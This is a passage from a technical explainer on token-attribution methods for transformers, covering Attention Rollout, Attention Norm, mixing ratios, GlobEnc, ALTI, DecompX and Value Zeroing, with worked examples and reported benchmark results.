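Some recent work studies the rollout matrix itself, as a summary of how attention spreads information through a network. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), for example, computes the rollout of a two-layer causal transformer to estimate how many dimensions the model effectively uses. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) study what happens to the matrix as layers accumulate. They don't consider rollout a causal explanation or a faithful account of the whole model.

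The answer is that its rows become more and more alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard quantity from the theory of Markov chains:

κ(R) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

κ is 1 if any two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all the rows are identical. In the two-token example, κ is 0.7 for Â1, 0.6 for Â2 and 0.42 for their product. With two tokens, κ for the product always equals the layers' κ values multiplied together. With more tokens, multiplying those values gives only an upper limit, and the actual κ is often far lower.

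Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, treating each measurement as a token. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, but the coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test data, fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. With 20 layers, rollout gives practically the same scores for every target, so it can no longer show which token contributed to which.

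The row that all the targets come to share can still carry some information. In the trained models, it clearly favoured some measurements over others, while in untrained models it was close to uniform. The full ranking of measurements from this row was nearly uncorrelated with a gradient-based ranking of their effect on the prediction, but on average the two rankings shared at least half of their top six.

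Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found a similar convergence in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. For the largest model, with 24 layers, the coefficient of the rollout averaged over 512 images was 0.0022. DINOv2's patch vectors must differ from one another, because they can be used to outline objects and estimate depth at each point of an image. If rollout described the whole computation, they would be nearly identical. Rola concludes that what keeps the patches distinct must be in the parts that rollout omits or simplifies: the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks, normalization and the true strength of the residual connection.

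## What does Attention Norm add by measuring the value vectors?

Raw attention weights and Attention Rollout both ignore the vectors that the weights multiply. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a score that includes them. A head's output for target i is the sum of the vectors α_ij f(x_j), one for each token, so they scored token j by the length of its vector in that sum:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

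The double bars mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since the weight is never negative, the score is the weight times the length of the transformed value vector. The method is called Attention Norm because "norm" is the mathematical word for length.

The three-token example from the first section, where one head updates C, gives these scores:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Attention Norm | Share of the total |
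|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 7% |
| B (content word) | 0.3 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 81% |
| C (target) | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 12% |

A has twice B's weight, but B's score is about eleven times A's, and A drops from first to last in the ranking. The shares are only for comparing tokens. The three lengths add up to 0.83, but the output (0.66, 0.4) has a length of 0.77 because the vectors don't all point the same way. C's score counts only what C contributes through attention, not its residual vector.

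Effective attention also ranked B first and A last, but it became equal to the raw weights once a third entry made the three vectors linearly independent. That entry raised A's Attention Norm only from 0.06 to 0.08, still the lowest of the three. Kobayashi and colleagues found that Attention Norm differed from raw attention in BERT even on short texts.

Kobayashi and colleagues also argued that gradients taken inside the attention block have the same weakness as attention weights. If the weights are held fixed, the derivative of the head's output with respect to f(x_j) is α_ij, which does not depend on the size of f(x_j). They acknowledged that this is a simplified case.

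### Combining the heads

To score a token for a whole layer, one adds up the vectors from all the heads and then measures the length of the result:

‖Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j)‖

The order of adding and measuring matters because the layer passes on only the sum. Suppose two heads add (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.5, −0.2) to the target from token B. Together they add only (0.1, 0.1), which has a length of 0.14. Measuring each vector first and then adding the lengths would give 0.67 + 0.54 = 1.21, which would make the contribution look large. An average of attention weights can't show this cancellation.

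Kobayashi and colleagues left out the output bias b_O, which adds the same vector whatever the tokens are, but kept the value bias b_V inside f. A head's weights sum to 1, so the head always adds the whole of b_V W_O, however it distributes its attention. Attention Norm still includes part of this constant in each token's vector, in proportion to the token's weight. This doesn't happen in models without value biases, such as Llama.

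### How much the lengths vary in BERT

If every transformed value vector in a head had the same length, Attention Norm would rank tokens exactly as attention weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths in BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. They calculated each head's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22 over the 144 heads, so a vector's length typically differed from its head's mean by about a fifth. In the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

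Most of this variation comes from the head's own matrices. The vectors that enter a layer vary less in length, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, partly because BERT normalizes them at the end of the layer below. The matrices then stretch some directions more than others. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, the largest stretch was at least 1.8 times the smallest.

A typical variation of a fifth would not matter much if it had nothing to do with the weights. But for the tokens that attract the most attention, weight and length tend to move in opposite directions:

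| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separators | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

When a separator receives a large weight, its transformed value vector tends to be short, so the product stays small. Kobayashi and colleagues added up the scores by token type and found that separators, the opening marker and punctuation generally contributed little, despite their large attention weights. For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated.

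Common words also tend to have shorter f(x) vectors than rare words, although they receive about as much attention. Kobayashi and colleagues reconstructed BERT's training data and ranked words from the most common to the rarest. This rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x) and 0.06 with the attention weight.

The correlation with length was still 0.69 without punctuation marks and special tokens. These are very common (the full stop ranks second and the comma third out of about 30,000), so they could have produced the original result on their own. Excluding them raised the correlation with weight to 0.28, so the weights also slightly favour rarer words. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent words because they help little in predicting masked words. This is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish the reason.

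### Attention that adds almost nothing

These lengths support Clark and colleagues' proposal that attention to a separator is a no-op. A head can give a separator a large weight and still get very little from it, because the separator's vector is short.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, makes the argument with the triangle inequality. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together:

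‖Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a separator with a vector of length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to words with vectors of length 2. Its output can't be longer than 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. The residual connection adds this short output to the target's old representation, which stays almost unchanged. If the head gave all its attention to the words, its output could have a length of up to 2.

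Tokens that attract heavy attention in this way are now called attention sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head that gives all its attention to one token adds nothing only if that token's value vector is zero. If the vector is short, the head adds almost nothing. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have confirmed that sinks have small value outputs in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo, but the mechanism that shrinks the vectors is still unclear.

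### Finding the German word behind an English one

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested Attention Norm on cross-attention, which gives a translation model's decoder access to the source sentence. They used word alignment, the task of linking each word of a translation to the source word it translates. People can label the correct links, though these labels may not show which source words the model used.

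They trained a German-to-English transformer five times on European Parliament proceedings, with different random starting points. Its decoder had six layers with four cross-attention heads each. For each English word, they picked the German token with the highest score in a given layer and compared the resulting links with hand-made ones. They fed the decoder a reference translation word by word, instead of its own output, so that its English words matched those in the hand-made links.

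The measure is the alignment error rate, or AER. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. Let A be the system's links, S the sure links, and P the sure and possible links together. Then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count links and ∩ picks out those that two sets share. If a system makes four links, of which three are sure and one is possible, and the annotators marked four sure links in all, its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.125, or 12.5%. When there are no merely possible links, the rate is 1 minus the F1 score, as *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) notes.

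Suppose the German text contains "ein Schüler", and the decoder has just received "a" and must predict "student". Kobayashi and colleagues found that at this step, the early layers concentrate on "ein", which matches the input word, and the later layers on "Schüler", which matches the output word. One can therefore align "student" with its German counterpart by using the later layers at the step that predicts it, or the early layers at the next step, when "student" is the input. The table gives the error rates in percent for the best layer. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer.

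| Model and score | Aligning with the output word | Aligning with the input word |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| 4 heads, Attention Norm | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| 8 heads, attention weights | 49.3 | 38.7 |
| 8 heads, Attention Norm | 43.4 | 26.3 |

Attention Norm made fewer errors in all four comparisons. The improvements for the input word are less certain, because the results for attention weights varied widely between training runs. Their standard deviation was 3.7 points with four heads and 8.9 with eight, compared with 1.5 and 1.9 for Attention Norm.

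For comparison, *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) reported error rates of 28.4 for fast_align and 21.0 for GIZA++. These statistical tools learn from translated text which words correspond, and they can use the complete source sentence and its complete translation. When aligning with the input word, Attention Norm had a lower error rate than fast_align but a higher one than GIZA++.

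Choosing the best layer requires hand-made links to check against. When aligning with the input word in the four-head model, Kobayashi and colleagues could instead choose the layer with the highest average Attention Norm, which also gave an error rate of 25.0. But the same rule gave 83.0 for the output word, and they couldn't explain the difference. A high average score doesn't reliably identify a layer that aligns words well.

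The choice of step also affected the error rate more than the choice of score. With attention weights and four heads, switching from the output word to the input word lowered the error rate by 17.9 points, while switching to Attention Norm lowered it by 6.3 points at most. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reached an error rate of 20.9, about as good as GIZA++'s, with attention weights alone by using the input word and the third decoder layer.

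### Why the alignments improved

The attention weights' errors came largely from the marker at the end of the German sentence, which often received the highest weight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, used the same translation set-up and found that this marker's value vector had a length of almost zero in every head. In one of their five trained models, the final full stop had this role instead. As with BERT's separators, the small value vector cancels the high attention weight, which is why Attention Norm seldom picks these tokens.

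As a simpler remedy, Ferrando and Costa-jussà then set the attention weights on the end marker and the final full stop to zero and picked the German token with the highest remaining weight. The error rate fell to 39.3 for the output word and 23.5 for the input word, slightly lower than with Attention Norm. Much of the benefit of measuring lengths in this experiment therefore probably came from discounting these two tokens. With Attention Norm, though, one doesn't need to know in advance which tokens to discount. Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't also mask the two tokens for Attention Norm, so their experiment doesn't show how much the lengths help in choosing among the remaining words.

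A better alignment is not necessarily a more faithful account of the model, either. Ferrando and Costa-jussà give an example in which the English translation of a German sentence contains "ladies and gentlemen". Once the decoder has "ladies and", it can predict "gentlemen" without much help from the German. They added a little random noise to the German or the English word vectors and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding English words, and at that step the decoder gave much of its attention to the end of the German sentence.

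The same pattern appeared across the test set. More than half of the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions, which often depend on the preceding English words, compared with 6.8% of numbers. When the hand-made alignment links such a word to a German one but the attention weights do not, the weights may correctly reflect how little the decoder took from the German.

Specialized tools have since become far better at word alignment. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent word aligners on 208 sentence pairs from the same hand-aligned German–English collection. The best aligner, which was trained on hand-made links for this language pair, had an error rate of 7.8.

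### Length without direction

Attention Norm gives two vectors of equal length the same score, even though one may point the same way as the rest of the sum and make the output longer, while the other points the opposite way and cancels part of it.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights take direction into account. Write o_i for the output of a head at target i, and θ_ij for the angle between this output and f(x_j). The contribution weight is then

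c_ij = α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖ × cos θ_ij

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights for a target sum to 1, and a negative weight means that the token's vector points partly opposite to the output. In the three-token example, A, B and C have contribution weights of about 0.07, 0.87 and 0.07. C adds a longer vector than A, but A's vector is closer to the output's direction, so their weights are about equal.

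In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine between a token's transformed value vector and the combined output of all the heads averaged only 0.012, with both positive and negative values. A token with a long vector therefore doesn't necessarily reinforce the output.

They compared the scores in four decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters by removing selected tokens, which meant setting their transformed value vectors to zero. A good score should distinguish tokens whose removal greatly worsens the model's predictions from tokens whose removal hardly matters. They did not remove attention sinks, and they ranked tokens by the absolute value of the contribution weight, because a large negative contribution also affects the output. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by the vectors' lengths helped, and also accounting for direction brought the largest improvement.

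Contribution weights can also miss a token's effect. A token whose vector is at right angles to the output has a contribution weight of zero, even though removing the vector would change the output.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had already objected to relying on length alone. They found that the transformed vectors in BERT-type models point in many directions, especially in the early layers, so measuring only their length leaves out information. They also pointed out that a few entries of these vectors can be unusually large, and these can dominate the Euclidean length because it squares every entry.

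Their alternative measures how close each transformed vector lies to the output of the whole attention block. It uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries without squaring them. With y_i for the block's output, T_i(x_j) for the part of it that comes from token j, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute entries, the score before rescaling is

max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁)

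Dividing each token's score by the sum of all the scores gives that token's share. A token whose vector lies close to the output gets a high share. However, a token that adds nothing and a token whose vector points directly against the output both score zero.

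## How do the residual connection, normalization and feed-forward block change the scores?

Attention Norm measures only what attention adds to a target token. The layer then adds the target's old vector, normalizes the sum and sends it through the feed-forward block, and each of these steps can change the tokens' relative contributions.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended Attention Norm to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and the normalization that follows it. The paper covers BERT-type encoders, which normalize after each block.

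### Splitting the attention block exactly

Let u_i be the sum that enters normalization and u_ij token j's part of it. For every token except the target, u_ij is the vector that Attention Norm already measures, added up over the heads. The residual connection carries only the target's own vector, so x_i belongs to the target's part:

u_ij = Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j) for j ≠ i

u_ii = Σ_h α^h_ii f^h(x_i) + x_i

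Normalization looks harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum, and standard deviations don't add up. But the model has already computed this number for the text in question. With s(u_i) held at its observed value, the division only multiplies every entry by a constant, which distributes over addition. Subtracting the mean also distributes, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Therefore

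LN(u_i) = Σ_j z_ij + β, where z_ij = (u_ij − m(u_ij)) / s(u_i) ⊙ γ

Like Attention Norm, this leaves out the output bias b_O.

In the three-token example, the sum (0.66, 2.4) has a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.87. With γ set to 1 and β to 0, normalization turns it into (−1, 1).

| Token | Part of the sum | Mean of the part | Part after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | (0.06, 0) | 0.03 | (0.034, −0.034) |
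| B (content word) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.45 | (0.172, −0.172) |
| C (target, with residual) | (0, 2.1) | 1.05 | (−1.207, 1.207) |

The parts in the last column add up to (−1, 1), apart from rounding, so the split is exact. But it doesn't show what the output would be without a given token. Without B's vector, the sum would be (0.06, 2.1), which also normalizes to (−1, 1) because the standard deviation would change too. This is an extreme case, since any vector of two unequal entries normalizes to (−1, 1) or (1, −1), but the standard deviation depends on every token in real models as well. The split also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't count a token's influence on those weights.

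### The mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues used these parts to compare what a representation gets from other tokens with what it keeps of its own. They defined the mixing ratio as

r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} z_ij‖ / ( ‖Σ_{j≠i} z_ij‖ + ‖z_ii‖ )

They calculated the ratio for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained version of BERT that Facebook released in 2019, on 992 Wikipedia passages. They also calculated versions that leave out some of the steps. For raw attention, for example, the ratio is the share of a token's attention that goes to other tokens. The table gives the averages over all tokens and layers, next to the values for the three-token example.

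| What the ratio takes into account | Three-token example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 90% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention Norm | 88% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with rollout's half-and-half rule | 45% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention Norm and the residual connection | 26% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention Norm, the residual connection and normalization | 15% | 18.8% | 16.2% |

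Attention Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one-half, and therefore overstates how much context BERT-base mixes into each token per layer by a factor of about 2.6. This error compounds across layers. If context supplied 48.6% of each representation in each of the 12 layers, the direct path from an input token to its own final representation would keep 0.03% of the total weight, compared with about 8% if context supplied 18.8%.

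No other constant would suit every case either, because the ratio for single tokens in BERT-base ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. It tends to fall in later layers. In the middle and later layers, the ratio is 19% to 30% for mask tokens, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. This makes sense because a mask token has no word to preserve and BERT has to fill it in from the context. The average ratio also depends on model size. It is 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large. It hardly depends on chance in training, since 25 copies of BERT-base with different random starting points averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

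### Why attention adds so little

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for the short attention output: heads often put large weights on short vectors, as the separators show, and the value and output matrices shrink vectors. The researchers estimated that BERT-base's matrices would multiply the length of a random vector by 0.88 on average, and BERT-tiny's by 1.86, which fits BERT-tiny's higher mixing ratio. However, RoBERTa-base's matrices multiply the length by 1.30, and the model's mixing ratio is still only 16.2%, so shrinking can't be the general explanation.

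Normalization lowers the ratio a little further. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the learned weights γ, which seem to scale down the entries where attention adds most. Subtracting the mean can also lower the ratio. In the three-token example, where γ is 1, it causes the whole fall from 26% to 15%.

The low ratios may explain why other researchers could remove the attention patterns of many heads, or make them uniform, with almost no loss of performance. The ratios also vary with word frequency. In BERT-base, common words tend to take in relatively more context than rare words, which keep more of their own vector. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, and its mixing ratio is −0.54. Kobayashi and colleagues see this as a useful way of emphasizing informative words, but the pattern doesn't hold in smaller models. The correlation is close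 to zero in BERT-medium and 0.42 in BERT-mini.

### Does a low ratio mean little mixing?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the mixing ratio counts the whole residual vector as the target token's own contribution. Above the first layer, that vector is the output of the layer below, so it already contains information from other tokens. A low ratio would then show only that the layer adds little new context. The representation could still consist mostly of information from other tokens.

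The compounding calculation supports this objection. Even at a mixing ratio of 18.8% per layer, only about 8% of the final representation would come through the token's own position at every layer. Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based estimate was similar, with a median of 10.7% for the position's own word after BERT's last layer. The close match is partly luck, because ratios of lengths aren't true shares and the two methods give different rates of mixing. After the first layer, the word's own share is 30.6% by the gradient-based estimate, but would be 81% with a constant mixing ratio. On either estimate, though, roughly nine-tenths of a final representation comes from context or through other positions.

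The ratio works better as a measure of what one layer adds. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) ran Attention Rollout with raw attention weights but replaced the fixed one-half with measured mixing ratios. The rank correlation with gradient-based scores rose from −0.24 to 0.19 on film reviews and also rose on two other tasks. The measured ratios therefore contain information useful for tracing contributions through the whole network.

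Kobayashi and colleagues are right that each attention block mixes little, and the objection is also right that the representations are highly contextual. The two claims would conflict only if the ratio for one layer measured all the context in a representation. The large residual does cause a practical problem for layer-wise scores, because it leaves only a small share for all the other tokens. This is probably one reason why the extended norms do poorly at highlighting cue words.

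### GlobEnc: both normalizations, then rollout

Modarressi and colleagues continued the split of the attention block's output, z_i, through the second residual connection and the second normalization. GlobEnc leaves out the vector that the feed-forward block adds and approximates token j's part of the layer's output as

y_ij ≈ (z_ij − m(z_ij)) / s(z_i + FF(z_i)) ⊙ γ_2

where γ_2 holds the weights of the second normalization. The feed-forward block still affects the standard deviation, but this is the same number for every token, so it can't change their ranking within a layer.

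The layer-wise score is the length of y_ij. GlobEnc then multiplies these score matrices across layers, as rollout does, but without mixing in an identity matrix, because the scores already include the residual connection. The split within a layer is exact except for the missing feed-forward vector. Rollout adds a second approximation by replacing each vector with its length.

Modarressi and colleagues compared the results with gradients multiplied by the input vectors, using BERT models trained on three classification tasks. All scores in the table use rollout to combine layers.

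| Layer-wise score | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half rule | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Attention Norm, half-and-half rule | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Attention Norm with the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
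| GlobEnc, with both normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including the first normalization is mathematically exact, but it ruined the correlation unless the second was included too. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalization has a few extreme weights in γ, and that one normalization tends to reduce the entries the other enlarges. They suspect that the two partly cancel, in which case a score calculated between them would depend mainly on a few inflated entries. Including more of a layer therefore does not always improve the score, because it matters where the calculation stops. The 18.8% mixing ratio also stops after the first normalization, but the ratio without normalization, 22.3%, leads to the same conclusion.

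### ALTI: distance to the output, then rollout

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) uses Ferrando and colleagues' alternative to vector length, which scores a token by how close its vector z_ij lies to the attention block's output. It turns these scores into shares and multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as in rollout. The vectors come from the exact split of the attention block, but other distance measures could be used, and rollout is still an approximation. ALTI also ignores everything after the first normalization.

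Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table shows the average fall for BERT; larger is better.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Best gradient method | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
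| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients in its own evaluation but did worse than the best gradient method on all three tasks here. Agreement with gradients is evidently not enough to show that a score identifies the tokens a prediction depends on.

Most of ALTI's advantage seems to come from comparing vectors with the output. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced Manhattan distance with Euclidean distance, the result for film-review sentences was still 0.300, compared with 0.134 for plain vector lengths. Those lengths included only the first normalization, the version that had failed in Modarressi and colleagues' test, so the comparison probably overstates ALTI's advantage somewhat. The second normalization matters a great deal for lengths but apparently not for distances to the output, since adding it to ALTI made a negligible difference.

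### DecompX: carrying the vectors through every layer

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each vector to a single number before combining layers, which discards the vector's direction. As in Attention Rollout, contributions along different paths can then add up but not cancel.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoided this by keeping the vectors separate all the way through the model. Let x_ik be the part of position i's vector that comes from input token k. Before the first layer, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. In each layer, attention then produces the parts

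a_ik = Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij x_jk W^h, where W^h = W_V^h W_O^h

Token k can therefore contribute to position i through any position j whose representation already contains a contribution from k. The residual connection adds x_ik to a_ik, and the normalized result can be split by token as before.

For the feed-forward block, DecompX needs a rule to divide the output of the nonlinear function g. Let p be one of the numbers that enter g, and p_k token k's part of it. DecompX draws a straight line from zero to the actual point (p, g(p)) and gives each token

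p_k × g(p) / p

The parts always add up exactly to g(p), but there is more than one way to divide it. In an earlier example, one token supplied 2 and another −1 to a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The total of 1 passes through unchanged, so DecompX assigns 2 to the first token and −1 to the second. Shapley values would assign 1.5 and −0.5, which also add up to 1. Modarressi and colleagues call their way of dividing g(p) an approximation.

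DecompX also divides the biases among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's vector. This rule is also a choice, based on preliminary results. Finally, DecompX carries the vectors through the classification head, the small network that turns the last representation into a score for each class. Each token gets a positive or negative number for each class, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that class. DecompX therefore doesn't need rollout or vector lengths.

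Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in growing proportions and averaged the fall in the probability of BERT's original answer.

| Method | Film reviews | Inference between sentences | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
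| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Part of this lead comes from the classification head. Removing it hurt DecompX more than removing the feed-forward block or the biases. With the head, DecompX explains a particular prediction, while GlobEnc and ALTI explain only the representation behind it. Carrying the vectors also helped by itself. Even without the head, the feed-forward block and the biases, DecompX did better than GlobEnc, which shows that rollout loses useful information.

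Scores that work well on BERT may not suit another model. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) used GlobEnc and DecompX scores from a BERT model to shorten prompts for five larger language models. Keeping only the highest-scoring half of the tokens lowered accuracy at classifying sentiment by 1.5 to 3.2 points with GlobEnc and by 8 to 33 points with DecompX. OpenAI's o3-mini was 64% accurate with the half that DecompX scored highest and about 89% accurate with a random half. DecompX did better than GlobEnc on mathematical problems, although both lost much of the original performance.

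### What the feed-forward block changes

In their later study of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues divided the output of g with integrated gradients. This method raises the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way. They describe DecompX's rule as a coarse linear approximation and their own as free of approximation. For this function, however, the two rules give the same answer. Since g depends only on the total p, and g(0) = 0, token k's share is

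p_k ∫₀¹ g′(tp) dt = p_k × (g(p) − g(0)) / p = p_k × g(p) / p

The two methods still treat biases differently, and Kobayashi and colleagues analyse one layer at a time.

The change in the pattern of contributions at each step was measured as 1 minus the rank correlation between the scores before and after it. The feed-forward step changed the pattern by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes came in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

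The feed-forward block strengthened certain kinds of word pairs, such as pieces of one word ("stud" and "ies"), words in a phrase ("rather than"), and repetitions of the same word. Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain this, because it correlated with the strengthening at only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT.

The steps that follow undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that the second residual connection carries is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, so the old proportions largely survive. (One formula in the paper's appendix adds this connection only to the target's own part. It should add z_ij for every token j, because the connection carries all of their parts.)

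The next normalization shrinks a few entries in which the feed-forward output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the lowest normalization weights, about eight of 768, the average change due to the feed-forward step was only 0.09 in BERT, compared with 0.21 before, and it nearly vanished in GPT-2, where it dropped to 0.02 from 0.15. This may be why adding the feed-forward block to GlobEnc improved its results only slightly.

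## How does Value Zeroing measure a contribution by removing it?

The scores described so far measure the size of each token's part in the sum of vectors a layer computes. Value Zeroing removes one token's part and measures how much the layer's output changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced the method in 2023 for encoders, to cover everything in a layer, including the feed-forward block. Because the method only compares outputs, it needs no rule for dividing the result of a nonlinear function among the tokens.

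### The procedure

To score the tokens in one layer:

1. Run the model on the text as usual. Keep the vectors x_i that enter the layer and the vectors y_i that leave it.
2. Choose a token j and set its value vector to zero in every head of the layer. Leave the queries, the keys and all the attention weights as they were.
3. Recompute the layer's output for each target i, including the residual connection, normalization and the feed-forward block. Call the result y_i^(−j).
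4. Record the cosine distance between the new output and the original one.
5. Restore token j's value vector and repeat with the next token.

The cosine distance is

d_ij = 1 − (y_i · y_i^(−j)) / (‖y_i‖ ‖y_i^(−j)‖)

It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing each target's distances by their sum gives scores that sum to 1, like attention weights:

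s_ij = d_ij / Σ_k d_ik

Value Zeroing computes each layer's scores from that layer's original input, so zeroing a value vector in layer 3 doesn't affect the scores for layer 4. It also leaves the residual connection intact, so when j is the target itself, the score measures only what the target adds to its own representation through attention.

The same steps work in decoders, where tokens after the target always score zero because their attention weights are zero. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) extended the method to encoder-decoder models that transcribe speech. They calculated separate scores within the encoder, within the decoder and between the two. For the last, they zeroed the value vectors that the encoder supplies to cross-attention and measured the change in the decoder's representation.

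### The three-token example

In the example from the first section, one head updates C using the separator A, the content word B and C itself. Suppose the layer consists only of attention and the residual connection, so C's output is (0.66, 2.4). (With normalization, every output here would be (−1, 1), and all the distances would be zero.)

| Zeroed token | C's new output | Cosine distance | Share of the total |
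|---|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | (0.60, 2.4) | 0.00027 | 0.9% |
| B (content word) | (0.06, 2.1) | 0.0286 | 98.8% |
| C (target) | (0.66, 2.3) | 0.00006 | 0.2% |

The three scores that apply to a single head now give three different rankings:

| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) |
| Attention Norm | B (0.67) | C (0.10) | A (0.06) |
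| Value Zeroing | B (0.0286) | A (0.00027) | C (0.00006) |

Attention Norm and Value Zeroing both put B far ahead, but Attention Norm ranks C above A, while Value Zeroing ranks A above C. Attention Norm uses the length of each token's vector, and C's vector, (0, 0.1), is longer than A's, (0.06, 0). Value Zeroing uses cosine distance, which depends only on how far the output turns when a token is removed, not on how much its length changes. Removing A turns the output by 1.3 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees for C and 13.7 for B. A has more effect than C because its vector is nearly at right angles to the output, which already points mostly in C's direction.

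### The link with Attention Norm

Let u_i be the sum of the attention output and the residual vector, and let δ_ij be the vector that token j adds to it through attention:

δ_ij = Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(x_j)

Setting j's value vectors to zero changes u_i into u_i − δ_ij. The vector that disappears is exactly the one whose length Attention Norm reports, including its part of the value bias. If the layer ended there and we measured ordinary Euclidean distance, the two methods would give the same number:

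‖u_i − (u_i − δ_ij)‖ = ‖δ_ij‖

In the example, the Euclidean distances are 0.06, 0.67 and 0.10, the same as the Attention Norm scores.

Value Zeroing differs because it measures the effect after the rest of the layer and uses an angle. Write G for everything the layer does to u_i, so that y_i = G(u_i). If δ_ij is small, removing it changes the output by about J_i δ_ij, where the matrix J_i contains the rate at which each entry of the output responds to each entry of u_i. For small angles, the cosine distance is about half the square of the angle in radians, so

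d_ij ≈ ‖(J_i δ_ij)_⊥‖² / (2‖y_i‖²)

where ⊥ means the part at right angles to y_i.

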